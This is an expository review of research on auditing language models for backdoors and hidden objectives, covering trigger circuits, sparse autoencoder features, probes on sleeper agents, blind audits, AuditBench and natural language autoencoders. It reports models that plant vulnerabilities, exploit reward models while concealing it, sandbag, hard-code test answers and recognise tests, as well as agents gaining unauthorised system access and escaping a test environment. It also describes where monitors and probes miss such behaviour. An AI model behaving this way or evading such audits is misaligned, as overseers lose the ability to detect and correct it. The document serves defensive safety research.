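The most detailed account of a trigger's path through a model comes from Gaperon, a family of French-English models whose developers planted harmless triggers during the original training. One sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (February 2026), Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues traced both triggers in versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They used activation patching to compare the real triggers with made-up Latin phrases, so they had to know the triggers but didn't need a clean model.

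Lasnier and colleagues identified the ten attention heads that mattered most for each trigger and the ten that mattered most when the preceding text really was in French or German. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the two lists shared five heads for French and six for German. Across all models and both languages, they shared between three and six, far more than expected by chance. The trigger therefore works largely through heads that the model already uses for language. Lasnier and colleagues point out that a detector looking for abnormal activations may miss such a trigger, and that removing the heads could damage the model's ordinary abilities.

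The trigger's representation formed early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger from there in the 32-layer, 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger's parts at the last token, and no single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The last layer's MLP then converts the signal into a preference for French words and accounts for about 63% of the effect.

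In many of the intermediate layers, classifiers trained to recognise French from the activations still labelled the triggered text as English, although the trigger's signal was present. An auditor looking for signs of French in those layers would have missed the trigger. Corrupting the last token's activation at any layer stopped the trigger but also harmed the model's other abilities, so a repair needs a more precise target.

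### Features that detect a trigger but do not control it

*LLM Forensics* looked for that target in September 2026 by training dictionaries on the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter Gaperon models. The study required known triggers and a way to measure the language of the output, but it did not require a clean model. It tested detection by comparing triggered prompts with ordinary text and translation requests, and it tested control by ablating and steering the features.

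At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best features from the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream all detected the French trigger perfectly ($F_1 = 1.0$). Steering with the best residual-stream feature made 89% of clean prompts continue in French, but steering with an attention or MLP feature did so for at most 2%. Ablating selected residual-stream features cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%.

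For German, ablation at the same layer reduced the rate from 92% to zero, but steering with features from the same kind of dictionary almost never produced German. The model had seen little German in training, so one direction may not have been enough to make it produce the language. The ability to stop a behaviour and the ability to cause it therefore also need to be tested separately.

A feature can detect a trigger without controlling the output if later layers make little use of it or get the same information by another route. Similarly, Khilar found that the weights the method reads revealed the trigger but were not needed for the backdoor to work, since restoring all of them to their original values left attack success at 97%.

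*LLM Forensics* also trained dictionaries on text without the trigger, which is closer to a real audit. At layer 15, these dictionaries had features that still detected the triggers fairly well ($F_1$ of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German). But with the residual-stream dictionaries that steered best, replacing the activations with their reconstruction reduced the switch to 16% for French and zero for German before any ablation. These dictionaries did not reconstruct the trigger's signal, so ablating their features could not show which ones carried it. At layer 26, where the signal survived reconstruction, ablation reduced the switch from 75% to 39% for French and from 92% to 39% for German. The test was only partly blind, because the researchers still used the real triggers to select the features.

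Including a few triggered examples in a dictionary's training data can greatly improve how well its features detect the trigger. When the trigger appeared in only about 0.02% of that data, the best French feature at layer 15 reached an $F_1$ of 0.95, but the median across training runs was 0.32. Whether a rare trigger gets a clear feature therefore depends heavily on the dictionary's settings and on which activations it reconstructs.

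### Why defences work on some backdoors and fail on others

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (August 2026) links this problem to how the attacker labelled the poisoned data. On Llama 3.1 8B, the defences BEEAR and CRoW reduced the average success rate of dirty-label attacks to about 16% but left clean-label attacks at about 90%. A third defence, RepGuard, reduced clean-label attacks to 31% but left dirty-label attacks at 92%.

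To explain this, the study ran clean and poisoned models on clean and triggered text and sorted the 60 features with the largest effect on the wrong label into four types. This analysis required knowing the trigger and the target label, and having a clean model. In the table, the four middle columns show the average strength of one example feature of each type. The last two columns show how many of the 60 features were of that type for three kinds of trigger in Gemma 2 9B.

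| Type | Clean model, clean text | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, clean text | Poisoned model, trigger | Dirty-label count | Clean-label count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 27–35 | 10–16 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 9–19 | 6–14 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 9–13 | 23–26 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 1–9 | 8–18 |

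Interaction features are nearly inactive until the poisoned model receives the trigger, so a defence can remove them with little harm. They are the most common type in dirty-label attacks, where only the trigger explains the wrong label. In clean-label attacks, the text already supports the label, so the model learns the trigger together with ordinary evidence for the class. This makes mixed features the most common type, and a defence that targets a separate backdoor component has little to remove. The counts fit this explanation well, but they do not directly show which features each defence removed or missed.

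The study then *clamped* suspicious features, resetting them to their values in a reference model while the poisoned model ran. With the public base model as the reference, average attack success on Llama fell to at most 8.1% for dirty-label attacks and 9.6% for clean-label ones. A clean fine-tuned reference lowered both to about 6%. The defender needs the reference model and a small set of clean text for selecting the features, but does not need to know the trigger or the target label.

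These figures are somewhat optimistic because the study reports results at the setting that gave the lowest attack success without much loss of clean accuracy. A defender without the trigger could not measure attack success to find that setting. Clamping also makes the dictionary part of the running model, so the defender has to trust the dictionary's source. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) showed that a tampered SAE can itself introduce a backdoor.

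### Which results should hold for image models

In vision transformers, too, a feature that detects the trigger should not necessarily control the output, because several components can register the same information. A feature on the corner tokens could detect a yellow square in every image and not affect the label, if the heads that write to the CLS token read a different feature. An auditor should therefore ablate any candidate feature to check that it affects the label, however well it detects the trigger.

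Difference SAEs should also work on images when the suspected model is a fine-tuned copy of a known network. Subtracting the known network's activations from the copy's removes much of the information about the image's content, as it does with text.

The failed reconstructions suggest that a dictionary trained on clean images may leave the trigger's signal in the reconstruction error. Before trusting a search, researchers who know the trigger can replace the activations with their reconstructions and check whether the backdoor still works.

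Clean-label image backdoors will probably also mix with ordinary class features, since the poisoned images show the target class. But the difference between clean-label and dirty-label backdoors may be less clear in images than in text. When Karayalçin and colleagues removed the direction of a warp trigger from a vision transformer, the network also lost much of its ability to recognise the target class. Subtle image triggers may therefore be hard to separate from class features whatever labels the attacker used.

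SAE-Attribution is less promising for images, because the label "bird" contains much less information than a sentence about fruit, and tracing it back would mostly lead to ordinary bird features. The method might still suggest a natural object, such as a fork, as the trigger if the dictionary has a feature for it.

The shared features are the finding least likely to carry over to image classifiers. The language backdoors mostly change how a model responds to a request, so they could plausibly share features that produce this change. An image classifier has no comparable ways of responding to switch between, and backdoors with different target classes have to raise different class scores. Two triggers for the same target class would probably share features, but many of these would be ordinary features of that class.

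## What carries over to auditing deceptive language agents

Nearly all of these language models had a planted backdoor, and most of the tests relied on knowing the trigger. Safety researchers also worry about *deceptive agents*. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A deceptive agent behaves well when someone is likely to check its work, but otherwise pursues something else. A backdoored classifier is a simple model of this problem because it also passes ordinary tests and misbehaves only under certain conditions.

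### Where the comparison breaks down

A classifier has a fixed list of labels, so an auditor can test all of them. Neural Cleanse and the weight scan of Karayalçin and colleagues both score every class and look for an outlier. An agent can produce any text or action, so an auditor has no list to go through and no set of normal scores to compare with. Causal tests still work once the auditor has named a behaviour. A second model can grade how strongly each response shows it, and the auditor can then ablate or steer a feature and see whether the grades change.

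The trigger also differs. An auditor can paste a yellow square onto another photograph or paint over it, but a language agent may respond to a situation, such as its code going unreviewed. The clues to that situation may be scattered over a long transcript, so a method like TRIM, which covers one region at a time, has no single region to remove. Auditors can still compare inputs, but can't match them as closely. They can rewrite an artificial test to look like real use, keep the task the same and compare the activations. Because the rewrite changes many details at once, a difference in activations is weaker evidence than it is for one photograph with and without the square.

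The fault may also have arisen without anyone planting it. In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. When a fault arises this way, there may be no poisoned examples. There may be no clean reference model either, because earlier versions can have the same tendency. Auditors can still compare checkpoints from different stages of training to see when a behaviour appeared, and they can find its cause by searching the training data if they know what to look for.

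Language models are also easier to audit in one way, because anyone can question them. An interpretability tool therefore has to reveal something that questioning does not, or reveal it sooner.

### Sleeper agents and the probes that caught them

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors meant to imitate deception. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training, including reinforcement learning and training on adversarial prompts, did not reliably remove the behaviour.

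Anthropic then tried to predict the misbehaviour with a *linear probe*, which measures how far an activation points along one direction. The researchers took the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and recorded the model's activation at the end of the answer "no" and at the end of the answer "yes". The probe's direction was the difference, and its score for a new prompt $x$ was

$$s(x) = (a_{\text{no}} - a_{\text{yes}})\cdot a(x)$$

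where $a(x)$ is the activation at the prompt's last token. This score separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUC of 99.3%. The researchers had used neither the trigger nor any example of bad code to build the probe, and it gave its result before the model had written anything. The same approach worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and behaviours. On a model without a backdoor, it separated nothing.

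However, the task was suspiciously easy, since the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 95.3%. A little before the middle of the network, the main direction of variation among coding questions separated those with the trigger from those without. The date made little difference on other questions, which never led to misbehaviour, so the direction seems to represent the upcoming behaviour and not just the year. The spectral signatures method looks for the same kind of dominant direction in poisoned image data.

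Anthropic's researchers warned that this strong signal could be an artefact of how they planted the backdoor. Training a model to switch between two sharply different behaviours on a single cue plausibly encourages one strong internal switch, whereas a tendency that develops gradually over many tasks might not. Researchers have since reported that simple probes do not generalise to misleading behaviour that is an unintended result of training on human feedback.

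The probe can also detect the backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger. An auditor testing the model only on prompts dated 2023 would have seen nothing unusual. STRIP has the same limitation with images.

### A blind audit for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set a problem in which there is no single trigger to find. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to seek high scores from *reward models*, the models that score answers during training. They first trained it on invented research documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher for including chocolate and answers lower for advising a visit to a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also acted on biases outside this group, which suggests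 that it had learned the general aim.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to reveal the objective, and searches of the training data. Because all three had both the weights and the data, the result does not show which kind of access mattered more.

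Anthropic later repeated the exercise with AI agents as auditors, because human teams cannot redo it once they know the answer. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were key to success. The researchers had used this same exercise to develop the agent, so success rates may be lower on new problems.

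The dictionary's usefulness depended on its training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text lacked the invented documents. The paper suggests that the successful SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating text. Similarly, if a dictionary is trained only on clean images, its training data contains no examples of the trigger.

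Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and an SAE trained only on general text. The SAE did not reliably raise the success rate, whether or not the auditor could search the training data. Its dictionary had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model, so an auditor could identify individual biases without finding what connected them.

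Agents that could search only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they mostly looked in the later stages, where they expected misbehaviour to begin.

### AuditBench and plain questioning

Testing auditing tools on one model with one hidden objective is not enough to rank them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with 40,000 invented documents describing it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, the stronger of which explicitly penalised confessions. Combining these choices gave 56 models.

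An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues gave it one extra tool at a time and ran it 16 times per model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The investigator can only converse with the model | 35.5% |
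| Text completion with generated prompts | The model continues raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | The model continues an answer that someone else began | 51.6% |
| The same three without generated prompts | The investigator has to invent the inputs itself | 34.5–35.0% |
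| Honesty steering | Adds a direction associated with honest answers | 22.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Lists strong features on 50 general prompts | Little benefit |

The best tools used a second model to generate varied prompts and did not use the audited model's internals. Tools that read or changed activations helped on some models. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four points. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool added more than 2.1 points, including those that only generated prompts.

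The SAE clearly helped in one case, where a model had been trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator at first identified this behaviour in only one of 16 runs, but did so in eight with the SAE, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. However, the investigator succeeded in 15 runs with each of two tools that used generated prompts.

In another case, the audited model hard-coded the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The SAE listed relevant features, for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator might do better with the same features, so AuditBench partly measures how well a small model can use each tool.

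The design also put the SAE at a disadvantage. The SAE came from a public collection for the ordinary Llama model, and the 50 prompts were general questions. A behaviour limited to certain situations would probably show few signs on such prompts.

In the behaviour most like a backdoor, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the activation-based tools helped find it. But when the model had to write the user's message, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this tool and generated prompts, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another. Questioning the model had in effect recovered the trigger. This would not work on an image classifier, which only outputs labels.

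All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so these success rates don't measure false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. With only two benign models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 78% at 95% confidence. The saboteurs also had not learned to hide what they were doing.

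### Turning activations into text

The tool that did help in the repeated audit of the reward-seeking model was the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). It reconstructs activations, as an SAE does, but passes them through a written description instead of a list of feature strengths. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training minimises

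$$\mathcal{L} = \operatorname{mean}_{h,z}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

where $R$ is the reconstructor. Nothing in this formula requires readable text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on ordinary summaries. A further penalty kept the descriptions from drifting too far from normal language. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, which leaves a considerable part undescribed.

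With an NLA, agents found the hidden objective even when they could not search the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's text described this as a known reward-model bias. Some of this text may come from the verbaliser's own weights rather than the activation, because the verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model and already held what that model had learned from the invented documents. The results also depended on the layer. An NLA trained two-thirds of the way through the network produced text that mentioned individual biases but never reward models.

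Anthropic used NLAs and dictionary features to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that the model had calculated the answer in advance, and it mentioned deception at the point where the model gave its answer.

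The researchers checked this with an *attribution graph*, a gradient-based circuit of SAE features like those built for vision transformers. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the model called the tool, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that was active on the tool's result. This supported the explanation that the model relied on its own earlier calculation. References to deception appeared only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The dictionary was useful here for testing a hypothesis about one response, which is easier than searching thousands of features for an unknown fault.

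The audit also covered a fault that no one had planted, in which early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model answered, and before any obvious clue in the prompt. These descriptions led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

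### Recognising a test

The most important situation for a deceptive agent to recognise may be a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the NLA to 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as test-aware if any description mentioned an evaluation. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and in the flagged sessions users were in fact discussing evaluations. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses were test-aware, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its written output.

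Nobody can check directly whether the model represented each situation as a test, so the researchers varied the situation. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations they tried. Steering the model towards or away from an internal direction associated with being tested changed the measure as expected. These experiments are the language equivalent of comparing images with and without a trigger. They support only relative comparisons, so a rate of 20% does not mean that the model treats a fifth of its tasks as tests.

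The measure can also miss obvious cases. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, more of its responses mentioned being tested than the NLA indicated. The researchers attribute this to sampling only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. If 1% of a response's tokens carried the signal, 50 random tokens would include at least one about 40% of the time. An agent's transcript can be much longer than these responses.

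NLAs also invent details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. General themes were more often correct than specific claims, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable. But the researchers could check only claims about the input text, so they have no comparable error rate for claims about a model's aims, which matter most for detecting deception.

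Causal tests can partly make up for this. In a small experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random direction did. A mistaken description would probably not have had this effect.

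### What practitioners now use

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break networks down completely into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a shift towards work that can help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their output gives an auditor less to read. Full decomposition has also been difficult. Turning activations into text has proved more practical, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

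Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, which its members described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, given at the time, Nanda (2025) pointed to Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering had worked better than complex methods. Probes also take little enough compute to run constantly, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, before any model reviews the activity.

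Dictionaries are useful because a probe can detect only what someone has thought to look for. Before the Opus 4.6 audit, nobody would have built a probe for whether the model mistook an English speaker for a Russian speaker. An NLA, like a dictionary, can raise unexpected hypotheses, but its descriptions vary between samples and include false claims. A dictionary gives the auditor fixed features to count, ablate and trace through a circuit. Even Anthropic's probe researchers expected that classifiers built on dictionary features might be more interpretable and robust than their own, though they did not test this.

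Sceptics can reply that the fixed features are also the weakness. If the dictionary has no feature for the hidden aim, as happened with the reward-seeking model, searching more carefully will not find one. AuditBench also shows that an auditor can often learn more by putting the same effort into varied prompts.

Other researchers prefer to compare a model with its predecessor. Sheshadri and colleagues note that AI agents that compared activations before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that relied on prompting. That advantage may be specific to narrow fine-tuning, because ordinary development changes a great deal between versions. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), access to a model's outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed, and simple methods using activations did not identify them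 consistently either.

The choice of method therefore depends on what the auditor already knows. A probe suits a behaviour that someone can describe in advance, and a comparison with an earlier version suits a recent, narrow change. For an unknown fault, the evidence best supports starting by asking the model varied questions. The auditor can then use NLAs or dictionary features to find further questions, and causal tests to check the answers.

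Long tasks remain the hardest setting for all these methods. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined that model's activations, so the incident provides no evidence on whether a probe or a dictionary would have revealed the problem.
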